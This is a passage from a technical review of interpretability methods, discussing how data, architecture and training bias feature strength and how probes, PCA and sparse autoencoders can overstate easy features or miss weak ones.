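Other properties of the training data can change a representation while accuracy on familiar questions stays the same. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about two million parameters on facts, such as people's birthplaces, written in two artificial languages. The models recalled over 99% of the facts when tested in the language in which they had learned them. Accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%, and was low when the models' internal activity separated the two languages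 instead of grouping statements of the same fact.

Blum and colleagues made two versions of a dataset by adding the same new facts in different languages. One version evened out how often each answer occurred in the two languages. The other exaggerated the existing differences, which made language a better clue to the answer. Transfer between languages was worse in the second version. This is good evidence that the distribution of the data can make a feature such as language identity more prominent. However, the feature's role also changed, because language was more useful for predicting the answer in the second version.

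Frequency alone doesn't determine how many neurons respond to a kind of text. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond in similar ways across independently trained models. In larger Pythia models, more of these shared neurons' strongest responses were to code and mathematics, relative to those subjects' share of the text, and fewer were to general prose. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of text, so differences in frequency can't explain the shift, which is most likely due to model size.

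### Position in the output

A transformer that outputs several features in sequence tends to represent the earlier ones more strongly. Lampinen and colleagues found this with encoder-decoder transformers, in which an encoder reads the whole input and a decoder writes the answers one at a time. The encoder and decoder each had four layers and represented each token with 128 numbers.

The input was a string of 40 letters from A to I, divided into eight blocks of five. Each block determined one feature:

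- Four features were exact matches to a target of one, two, three or four letters, for example whether the block begins with A, B, C.
- Three features asked whether all but one of the letters matched a target of two, three or four letters.
- One feature was the parity of the number of matches with a four-letter target.

The remaining letters in each block were noise. Lampinen and colleagues built 128 datasets with the features in random order, so that no feature was always early or late, and trained a transformer on each. Features reported earlier generally explained more variance in the decoder, but position made little difference in the encoder.

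The decoder result depends on where Lampinen and colleagues measured the features. In the multilayer perceptron, all the features are in the same layer, so a larger share of the variance for one leaves less for the others. In the decoder, they measured each feature at the step where the model reports it, just before the network computes its scores for the possible answers. If a model reported e at the first step and h at the second, each feature's strength would be a share of a different total variance, and both could be 90%. The position effect therefore can't result from one feature's larger share leaving less variance for another.

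One possible cause is that the decoder receives its own earlier answers as input. Activity at a later step may then vary with those answers as well as with the current one, which would raise the total variance and lower the current feature's share of it.

Another possibility comes from *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), which examines self-attention, the operation by which each position in a transformer collects information from other positions. In an untrained network, position i takes a roughly equal average of the i positions up to that point, so the variance of the result falls as 1/i. The eighth position has one eighth of the variance of the first. But if the feature's variance and the total variance shrink by the same factor, the feature's share doesn't change. The shrinkage would then have to affect learning in some other way to produce the position effect, and nobody appears to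 have tested this.

It also seems that no one has moved the same feature to different output positions in a larger language model and measured its strength at each. Existing work mostly addresses related questions. For example, *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measures how much each input token contributes to the model's prediction. It finds that deeper layers give more weight to recent tokens, and that the final layer relies almost entirely on the token just before the prediction. These results describe the effect of input position and don't show how strong a feature is when the model reports it.

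*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) comes closer, because it measures how variance is spread over positions. In Mistral-7B, 5% of the positions held 68.4% of this variance, compared with 14.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 15.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. The proposed reason is that Mistral uses sliding-window attention, in which each token receives information directly from only a limited stretch of preceding text. Three models that differ in many ways can't establish the cause. They do show that a position effect found in one model may be much weaker in another. (Some models also have very large activations at the first token.)

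Results from prompt tokens may not carry over to output tokens. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that averaging activity over the tokens a model generates gives a different structure from averaging over the prompt. A study of position effects would have to measure the features as the model generates its answers.

### Number of input tokens and possible answers

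In the letter experiments, features that depended on more letters were generally stronger in the encoder, although no feature explained much of its variance. In the decoder, the number of letters had some effect, but the pattern was less clear. Simpler features explained more variance there, as they did in the multilayer perceptrons.

The way Lampinen and colleagues balanced the data may explain part of the encoder result. They made each feature true in half of the examples. For an exact match with four letters, half of the inputs therefore contain the same four letters in the same places, while a match with one letter fixes only one place, so knowing the answer tells us more about the input when the target is longer. Even an encoder that only preserved its input would show some advantage for longer targets, especially since Lampinen and colleagues joined the activity at all input tokens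 into one list before measuring it.

The number of possible answers had a clearer effect in the decoder. Lampinen and colleagues generated English sentences from a small grammar and trained transformers to report several properties of each one, including which nouns played particular roles, such as the main subject, and whether each of those nouns was singular or plural. Both tasks require finding the right noun, but the first has many possible answers and the second has only two. Noun identity explained far more variance than number did. The sentence's emotional tone (positive, neutral or negative) also explained more variance than its tense (present or past).

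Lampinen and colleagues point out that each possible answer has its own output unit, so a feature with more answers has more outputs to drive. Geometry contributes too. If a feature has K equally common answers, and the activity patterns for any two answers are a distance d apart, the feature explains a variance of

$$\frac{K-1}{2K}\,d^2$$

If the answers are equally likely and every pair is a distance d apart, the feature's variance is d²/4 for two answers and d²/3 for three, and it approaches d²/2 as the number of answers grows. In the running example, the two values of h are 2 apart, so the variance is 1. With ten answers, all 2 apart, the variance would be 1.8 and the strength of h would rise from 10% to 17%. Adding answers can at most double a feature's variance as long as the spacing stays the same. A larger difference in variance between two features would mean that the answers are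 also further apart or that the features differ in some other way.

Pretrained language models have a similar imbalance. According to *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a word's identity explains 19% to 38% of the variance in the activity at its last token, while its word class explains 1% to 3%. Most of the remaining variance depends on the context. These figures are consistent with an effect of the number of answers but don't isolate it. The models were trained to predict text, not to report either property, and word identity may matter more for prediction.

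### Differences between the encoder and the decoder

The same transformer can favour different features in different layers. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues used strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The string ([]{}) has a maximum depth of two, for example, because the square and curly brackets sit inside the round ones. The transformers had to report five properties:

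- the type of the first bracket
- the type of the first bracket at the greatest depth
- the greatest depth itself
- the number of outermost pairs
- the largest number of pairs directly inside another pair (or outermost pairs, if there were more of those)

In the decoder, the type of the first bracket explained much more variance than the features that depend on the nesting. It is the simplest of the five features because it depends on only one token. In the encoder, the greatest depth explained the most variance. Longer strings tend to have more complicated structures, but the pattern remained after Lampinen and colleagues corrected for length. The grammar experiment had a similar split. Sentence structure (whether one clause was nested inside another or the clauses were in sequence) was strongest in the encoder, while noun identity was strongest in the decoder.

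The bracket network was trained to report both nesting and the first bracket. A researcher who examined only its encoder could conclude that it mainly tracks nesting, while one who examined only its decoder could conclude that it mainly reads the first bracket.

The main text describes the first-bracket task as having two answers, but the appendix refers to the bracket's type, and there are 20 types. If the model had to choose among all 20, the number of answers may have contributed to the decoder result. The models also didn't learn all five features equally well. Lampinen and colleagues found no clear relation across training runs between accuracy on a feature and that feature's strength, but accuracy on each feature varied so little between runs that they could have missed one.

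### Plain convolutional networks and ResNets

In some image networks, the feature learned first does not end up the strongest. Lampinen and colleagues generated pictures of single objects in ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained two kinds of network to classify all three properties. One was a plain convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image layer by layer. The other was a ResNet, a convolutional network with residual connections that add a layer's input to its output.

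Both networks learned colour first and shape last. Colour was the easiest property for both, since a single pixel of the object is enough to determine it. In the plain network, colour was by far the strongest feature at the final pooling layer, which summarises the whole image, and was strongest by a smaller margin in the last hidden layer. In the ResNet, colour was briefly the strongest during training, but shape soon overtook it and remained strongest, again by a smaller margin in the last hidden layer.

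Lampinen and colleagues suggest that residual connections favour features that depend on larger areas of the input. The encoder results fit this, because the encoders also have residual connections and favoured features that were spread over more tokens. But adding residual connections to multilayer perceptrons didn't change their preference for the easy feature, so the connections can't be the whole explanation.

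The ResNet's preference for shape also disappeared when the task changed. Lampinen and colleagues trained both kinds of network on pictures with three objects. The networks reported the properties of one object, with only two possible answers for each, and whether the other two objects matched in colour, texture and shape. Both networks represented the basic properties more strongly than the relations, and both favoured colour and texture over shape. By the last hidden layer, the differences had almost vanished. Further experiments changed the labels and the number of objects separately:

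| Task given to the ResNet | Answers per property | Objects in the picture | Favoured properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report one object | 10 | 1 | shape |
| Report one object | 2 | 1 | shape, by a smaller margin |
| Report one object and ignore the others | 2 | 3 | colour and texture |
| Report one object and the relations between the others | 2 | 3 | colour and texture |

Reducing the number of answers weakened the preference for shape, and adding two irrelevant objects then reversed it. The table has no row for ten answers and three objects, so we don't know whether the extra objects alone would reverse the preference. Either way, the architecture has no fixed preference that a researcher could look up and correct for.

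### Optimisers, dropout and other settings

The training method can also close or reverse the gap between easy and hard features. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Lampinen and colleagues combined it with several optimisers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes.

Without dropout, all the optimisers produced a large gap in favour of the easy feature. With dropout, the gap persisted under plain gradient descent and AdaGrad. Under Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, the hard feature became slightly stronger than the easy one at moderate dropout rates. With most of the other optimisers, the gap also disappeared or reversed at moderate or high rates.

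The reversal appeared only at the end of training. When the networks had reached 90–95% accuracy on the hard feature, the easy feature was still stronger under every optimiser. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can therefore have opposite preferences because one trained for longer. Transformers trained on the letter strings, by contrast, kept much the same preferences with dropout, even with accuracy above 99%. Lampinen and colleagues expect networks in ordinary use to resemble the earlier stage, when easy features dominate, because those networks learn complicated tasks and rarely train to full convergence. This is reasonable, but they tested it only in small networks.

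Other settings mostly changed the size of the gap. It was larger in deeper multilayer perceptrons and in networks with smaller starting weights, while the width of the layers had little effect. Replacing the usual activation function with the smooth function tanh made the gap slightly smaller.

Learning order also had a weaker and less regular effect in transformers than in multilayer perceptrons. When Lampinen and colleagues introduced the letter features one at a time, the ranking in the encoder hardly changed after the first few features. In the decoder, learning a new feature temporarily disrupted the others. The variance explained by a feature often began to grow before the network was trained on it, probably because a transformer uses the same weights at every output step.

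### Why a fixed correction fails

If easy features were always stronger by the same factor, a researcher could divide their variance by that factor before comparing features. In the running example, dividing the variance of e by 9 makes it equal to the variance of h, which matches their equal roles.

Suppose another network, trained with Adam and dropout, gives e and h a variance of 1 each. The same correction would reduce e to 1/9 and leave h at 1, so their shares would be 10% and 90%. The uncorrected shares of 50% each would have been right, and the correction would introduce an error as large as the one it was meant to remove. For the ResNet trained on single objects, a discount for simplicity would increase the error, because the simplest property is already weaker than shape.

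Choosing the right factor would require knowing how the layer, architecture, task and training method combine in that particular network. Training on the hard feature first and counting every pattern of its inputs closed the gap in the simplest networks, but these steps are not practical for a language model that is already trained or for a brain, where nobody has a full list of the features the system computes.

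Some differences are easier to remove because they come from the measurement. Researchers can balance the test inputs so that rare and common features occur equally often, and they can compare features with the same number of answers at the same layer and output step. These precautions work only for features researchers already know to look for, and they do not remove the effects of training.

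## How probing results depend on feature strength and complexity

A researcher who already has a feature in mind can test for it with a probe. A probe only has to recover the feature's value, however little variance the feature explains. In the running example, a linear readout therefore recovers the easy feature e and the hard feature h equally well, despite the imbalance between them. This result depends on the example having no noise, unlimited data, and features that can both be read linearly. When any of these conditions fails, strength and complexity affect the probe's score.

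### Training and scoring a probe

Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes f for the network under study, f_l(x) for its activity at layer l on input x, z for the property of interest and g for the probe. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run labelled inputs through the network without changing its weights, and record f_l(x) at one layer (and, in a transformer, at one token position).
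2. Divide the recordings into a training set and a test set.
3. Fit g to predict z from f_l(x) on the training set.
4. Measure g's accuracy on the test set and compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

A linear probe computes

$$p(z \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(A\,f_l(x) + b\big)$$

The matrix A has one row of weights per label, b has one constant per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b to maximize the probability of the correct labels. A nonlinear probe is usually a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has one or two layers of nonlinear units between the activity and the scores.

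In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe and an MLP probe with one hidden layer to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. With 45 possible tags, the linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and the MLP reached 97.3%. These scores don't show that ELMo relies on parts of speech, and a network may still have information about a property when a probe for it scores near chance.

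### Features that are decodable but unused

In the parity experiment, a linear readout could recover the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy before training, when the network had not yet learned to use it. Trained networks also retain information they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some encoders only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. They then trained probes to distinguish past from present in other sentences. For one type of encoder, probe accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense-only training and 82.9% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Chance was 50%. Results were similar for distinguishing singular from plural subjects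 and objects.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for individual words, which Ravichander and colleagues had taken from a model trained on other text. When they started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, which was still above chance, and it was still about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

They also built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could tell whether a string contained c well above chance, though less accurately when the encoder had fewer units. Spare capacity may therefore be one reason networks keep irrelevant information.

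Information can also be decodable far from where a network uses it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, a probe using all 4,096 activations performed at ceiling in every layer, although interventions along one direction had their largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to that direction narrowed the search only to layers 0 to 15.

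### Features that a probe misses

Suppose the next layer of the running example uses whether e and h agree. They agree at two opposite corners of the rectangle and disagree at the other two, so no straight line separates the two pairs. The best line classifies three of the four corners correctly, but a linear probe trained in the usual way reaches only 50% accuracy, because agreement is uncorrelated with either component of the activity. An MLP probe with two hidden units can reach 100%.

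The information may be present even though the linear probe fails to decode it. The MLP probe succeeds, but it could be computing the agreement itself from e and h, so its success doesn't show that the network has computed the agreement. Much of the disagreement over how complex a probe should be comes from these two problems.

Nonlinear probes recover more from real models than linear probes do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) probed models that were reasoning about how to move through a grid. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a linear probe was 50.7% accurate at predicting which of four moves the model currently favoured, and an MLP probe was 62.6% accurate. Chance accuracy was 25%.

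The token position mattered at least as much. Dimofte and colleagues used a readout that translates internal activity into the words a model is disposed to produce, and ranked positions by how much probability it gave to direction words. An MLP probe trained on random positions in the same model scored 39.6% at other random positions but 52.8% at the highest-ranked ones. The advantage of high-ranked positions remained after they excluded places where the model had written a direction word, along with the two tokens on either side. Someone who had probed only random positions could have badly underestimated how much the model represented about its next move. (The ranking measures the prominence of related words, which is not the same as feature strength.)

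In principle, a system can compute with a feature without representing it in a form that a simple probe could decode. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step is systematic, but the intermediate results are designed to resist decoding. The method is too slow for many practical uses, so it is an unlikely model of what neural networks do.

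### Noise, small samples and regularisation

Now suppose a researcher records the layer in the running example with measurement noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best readout of either feature still takes the sign of the component along that feature's direction. If the feature's two values lie at distances +a and −a from the dividing line, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the readout is correct with probability

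$$\Phi(a/\sigma)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For e, a is 3 and the accuracy is 99.9%. For h, a is 1 and the accuracy is 84%. The noise is only in the recording, so the network still reports both features perfectly.

Averaging nine recordings of each input would cut the noise to a third and raise the accuracy for h to 99.9%. Rescaling the directions to equal variance would not help, because it would amplify the noise along v together with h. Noise matters most for brain recordings, since researchers can read an artificial network's activations exactly. Even in an artificial network, though, other features that share a direction with the one of interest can have a similar effect.

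The calculation assumes that the probe already knows the right direction. In practice it has to estimate the direction from examples, and a weak feature is harder to locate. Take a layer of 100 units with the same noise in every direction, and a simple probe whose weights are the difference between the average activity for the feature's two values. If the training examples cover the four states equally, the expected accuracies are roughly as follows:

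| Conditions for the probe | e | h |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 100% |
| Noise, best possible readout | 99.9% | 84% |
| Noise, 100 training examples | 99.8% | 76% |
| Noise, 20 training examples | 99% | 65% |

Regularisation, which penalises large weights to prevent overfitting, adds to the gap. Without noise, a probe needs the same weights as the network's final step, 1/3 for e and 1 for h. A penalty on squared weights is therefore nine times as large for h. A penalty on absolute weights can, at some strengths, set the weight for h to zero but not the weight for e, so the probe's accuracy on h is at chance.

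The bias is worse when an easy feature is correlated with the one of interest. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for h on inputs where e and h always agree. The smallest weights that give the right answer produce the output

$$0.9\,e + 0.1\,h$$

so the two features contribute in proportion to their strengths. On inputs where e and h disagree, this probe is wrong about h every time.

Lampinen and colleagues observed a similar bias in networks trained on easy and hard features. They fitted new classifiers to the networks' representations, using a label that both features predicted independently and equally well. When the features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on both equally. When the features were strong predictors, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. Linear and nonlinear classifiers showed the same pattern. A probe for a hard property may therefore be detecting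 an easier one that correlates with it, and this can't be ruled out unless the test set includes cases where only one of the two is present.

### Comparison with an untrained network

One control is to repeat the analysis on the same architecture with random weights and subtract:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{trained}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{untrained}}$$

Probing accuracy can be nearly as high for an untrained network as for a trained one. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network, and a linear probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) reports that probes on an untrained network were much less accurate than probes on trained ones when the probes had less training data.

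*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that findings should be tested against a null hypothesis based on random networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. A simple probe on a fully randomised version of the language model BERT predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative. Testing against randomised networks eliminated some false discoveries from probing and made the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise only some layers or use a partly trained network, depending on which explanation they want to rule out.

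Another possible baseline is a probe on a trained model that lacks the behaviour in question. The main probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) predicted which prompts would draw an unusual type of response from a 70-billion-parameter model, with an accuracy of 0.83 to 0.87 in the later layers. A probe on a one-billion-parameter model that never gave such responses reached 0.72, because the prompts that drew them from the larger model were more ambiguous than the rest. This ambiguity doesn't explain the gap of about 14 points between the two probes, but the larger model may simply have represented the prompts in more detail.

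These baselines correct for information that was already available in the input, but they don't show whether the network uses what it gained in training. They can also understate the importance of easy features. In the parity experiment, training raised accuracy on the easy feature by at most two points. Parity is hard to read from a random network, so its gain was probably close to 50 points. Ranking the features by gain would put the hard one far above the easy one, although their roles were equal.

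### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own ability to learn. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for all occurrences of that word. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying words and memorising their tags. They defined selectivity as

$$\text{Selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

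| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The MLP was barely better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo's representations. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it to guess the part of speech.

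Control tasks reveal memorisation by the probe, but they do not show whether the model uses parts of speech. They also make the selectivity score depend on the strength of another feature, word identity. Two layers could represent parts of speech equally well and still differ in selectivity because one represents individual words more strongly.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task with random tags reflects only what the probe itself has learned. A probe that worked by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe tested, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The representation may itself contain the information needed for the control task, because if a model distinguishes words, a probe can look up any fixed labelling of them.

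The control has to match the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will let the model answer directly. States from earlier in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes with the real labels had a higher AUROC (the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure) than probes with shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of about 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B. Position alone can't explain this difference, but another property that varies among states at the same position still could.

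### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the network's activity, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, so lower is better.

In their online code, the sender transmits the first few labels without a model. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and the examples divided into blocks B₁, B₂, …, B_S, the total is

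$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\, \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{g_{j-1}(z_m)}$$

Here |B₁| is the number of examples in the first block, z_m is the correct label of example m, and g_{j−1}(z_m) is the probability that the probe assigns to that label after training on all the blocks before B_j. A probe that learns quickly compresses the later blocks well, which keeps the total low. A second version, the variational code, adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed for the labels that remain uncertain. The two versions gave similar results.

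At ELMo's embedding layer, an MLP probe with two hidden layers scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the online code, which measures description length, took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter description length in all ten. Description length also distinguished trained networks from randomly initialised ones more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech test, a probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random weights, while the codes took 192 and 294 kilobits.

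Measuring description length largely removes the need to choose a probe size and a number of training examples, and it exposes memorisation, but it doesn't correct for feature strength. In the noisy version of the running example, even a probe given the right directions would need about 6 bits to transmit 1,000 values of e and about 510 bits for the same number of values of h. Learning the directions from examples would add more bits for h than for e. The code is shorter for e because e is easier to read, not because the network depends on it more.

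### Limits on the probe's capacity

Researchers can also restrict the probe directly. For a linear probe with K labels and d units, Hewitt and Liang replaced the weight matrix with a product of two smaller ones:

$$A = LR, \qquad L \in \mathbb{R}^{K \times \ell}, \quad R \in \mathbb{R}^{\ell \times d}$$

The probe can then use only ℓ directions of the activity. Reducing the hidden layer of a one-layer MLP from 1,000 units to 10 hardly changed its accuracy on real parts of speech (97.2%), but lowered its accuracy on random tags from 92.8% to 80.6%. This raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

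A smaller probe can memorise less, but it is also more likely to miss a feature that is encoded nonlinearly. Hewitt and Liang tested this with syntax, training probes to find the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. After tuning for selectivity, a bilinear probe, which combines the activity for two words through a single weight matrix, reached 91.0% accuracy, and an MLP with two hidden layers reached 92.8%. They conclude that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about syntax. That is plausible, but the MLP's selectivity was only 3.0, compared with 7.9 for the bilinear probe, so memorisation could explain part of the MLP's advantage.

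Cutting the number of training examples also limits memorisation, but in the running example it would lower probing accuracy far more for h than for e. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should examine the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity instead of fixing one level of complexity, because either is easy to achieve if the other is ignored. This avoids an arbitrary choice of probe, but with noisy recordings e would still score higher than h at every level of complexity.

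### What a probe result supports

Recent work mostly treats a probing result as a statement about a particular decoder. The 2026 survey of linear representations describes decodability as a matter of degree, because the same information may take more data or a more complex probe to extract. A careful claim would be that a linear probe trained on a given number of examples recovers a property from a certain layer and position. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers who infer that a network computes a concept because the concept is linearly decodable draw a conclusion that doesn't match what they measured.

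Hu and colleagues recommend connecting a decoded property to later activity or behaviour, usually by removing or changing the property and observing the effect. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) count a pattern of activity as representing something only if it can be reliably decoded and changing it alters behaviour in the expected way.

A probe's weights also don't establish which features a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They decomposed the model's activity with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activity from a few elements of a large learned dictionary. They made two rankings of the elements, one by alignment with the probe's direction and one by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 elements, where chance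 would give fewer than one. Removing elements on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed, while removing elements that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%.

Part of the mismatch arises because alignment ignores how active an element is. Tiwari and colleagues found that selecting elements in a way that accounted for activity flipped 17.6% of answers. The running example has the same problem. Judging importance by a probe's weights would make h look three times as important as e, which reverses the bias in the variance without correcting it.

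Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. That is reasonable if the probe would have found the feature had the network used it, but a probe might miss a feature that is weak, nonlinear, or concentrated at a few token positions. One check is to add a known signal of the same size as the feature to the recordings and see whether the probe detects it.

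Even a well-controlled probe needs labels, so it can't find a feature that nobody thought to test. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers focus on features that produce strong, easily detected signals and overlook others that matter to behaviour.

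## Principal components, plots and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who have no labels for a probe can use principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder to find candidate features without naming them in advance. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the activity varies most, and a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from which it can reconstruct the activity. In their standard forms, both methods are designed to preserve as much variance as possible, so they can miss a feature that accounts for little of that variance.

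### Ranking directions by variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activity and computes the covariance matrix C = 𝔼[xxᵀ]. The variance along a unit vector w is wᵀCw. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance, and each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier ones. Researchers often simplify a layer by keeping only the first k components, because no other choice of k directions preserves more variance.

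In the running example, the covariance matrix is

$$C = 9\,uu^\top + 1\,vv^\top$$

so the first component is u and the second is v. Keeping only the first turns the activity into 3e·u. This preserves 90% of the variance and all the information about e. The two values of h now produce identical activity, so even the most powerful decoder could not recover h. The output plays no part in the calculation, and the result would be the same if the network reported only h.

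Lampinen and colleagues tried the same truncation on one of their networks trained to report a single input (the easy feature) and a parity. With two components, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the parity stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the leading components instead, the parity was more robust than the easy feature.

The by-products of computing a hard feature may explain why two components were not enough for two features. If the layer in the running example also contains a by-product with a variance of 2, PCA ranks it ahead of h. Keeping two components then preserves 11/12 (92%) of the variance but loses h.

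### What a plot leaves out

A scatter plot of a layer usually shows only the first two principal components. For the network trained on the single input and the parity, this plot has two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the parity mixed together in each. The network therefore looks as if it does something very simple.

The parity appears in the next component, but it ranks lower when a network is trained on more easy features. If the running example had ten easy features, each with a variance of 9, h would be the eleventh component and explain 1/91 of the variance, about 1%.

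Lampinen and colleagues also tried t-SNE, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbouring points together. A small gap can remain visible in a t-SNE plot if it separates a point from its nearest neighbours. With a single easy feature, the parity was somewhat easier to see than with PCA. With enough easy features, the parity became hard to identify in the t-SNE plots too, while the easy features formed very clear clusters.

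### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A simplified version of a model can appear faithful until it is tested on harder inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer transformers on the same kind of bracket strings that Lampinen and colleagues used, nested at most ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Its attention mechanism compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each available position (the keys), and takes most of its information from the best matches.

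Friedman and colleagues reduced the keys and queries in the second layer to their leading singular vectors, which are closely related to principal components. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. A version with eight dimensions also failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 levels deep that the original handled correctly.

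The simplified keys and queries still captured coarse distinctions, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. These distinctions may be enough for familiar strings, but new strings require finer ones.

Larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code had a similar gap. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time (a head is one of several attention units working in parallel). The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Cutting one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on these names to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for the other languages. However, Java code with deeper nesting than in training produced no visible gap, perhaps because ordinary code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

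Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations. The training examples they used to compute the leading directions may not vary along the directions that matter for new inputs. Alternatively, those examples may contain all the relevant features, but some may be too weak to appear among the leading directions. The second explanation fits the results of Lampinen and colleagues, but nobody measured the strength of the features that these simplifications lost.

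Simplifying a model does not always cause the gap. Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that does not depend on variance, in which the model gives all its attention to the single best match. This version stayed faithful to the original on new bracket patterns. It differed only on more deeply nested brackets, where it was slightly more accurate.

### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

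A sparse autoencoder usually has many more dictionary elements than the layer has units, so it doesn't have to choose a few perpendicular directions. In the version described by Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, it turns the activity x into a list of element activations z, then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad x' = \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

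W_enc and b are learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and d_i is the direction of element i. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss when elements are active, so that only a few are active for any one input. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. Activating an element lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

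In the running example, leaving h out of the reconstruction adds an error of 1, or 10% of the variance, while leaving out e adds an error of 9. The sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder even more likely to drop h. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions u, −u, v and −v, each of length one. With activation a, the loss is (3 − a)² + λa for reconstructing e and (1 − a)² + λa for reconstructing h. The best activations are 3 − λ/2 for e and 1 − λ/2 for h, so the elements for h become inactive when λ reaches 2 and those for e when λ reaches 6.

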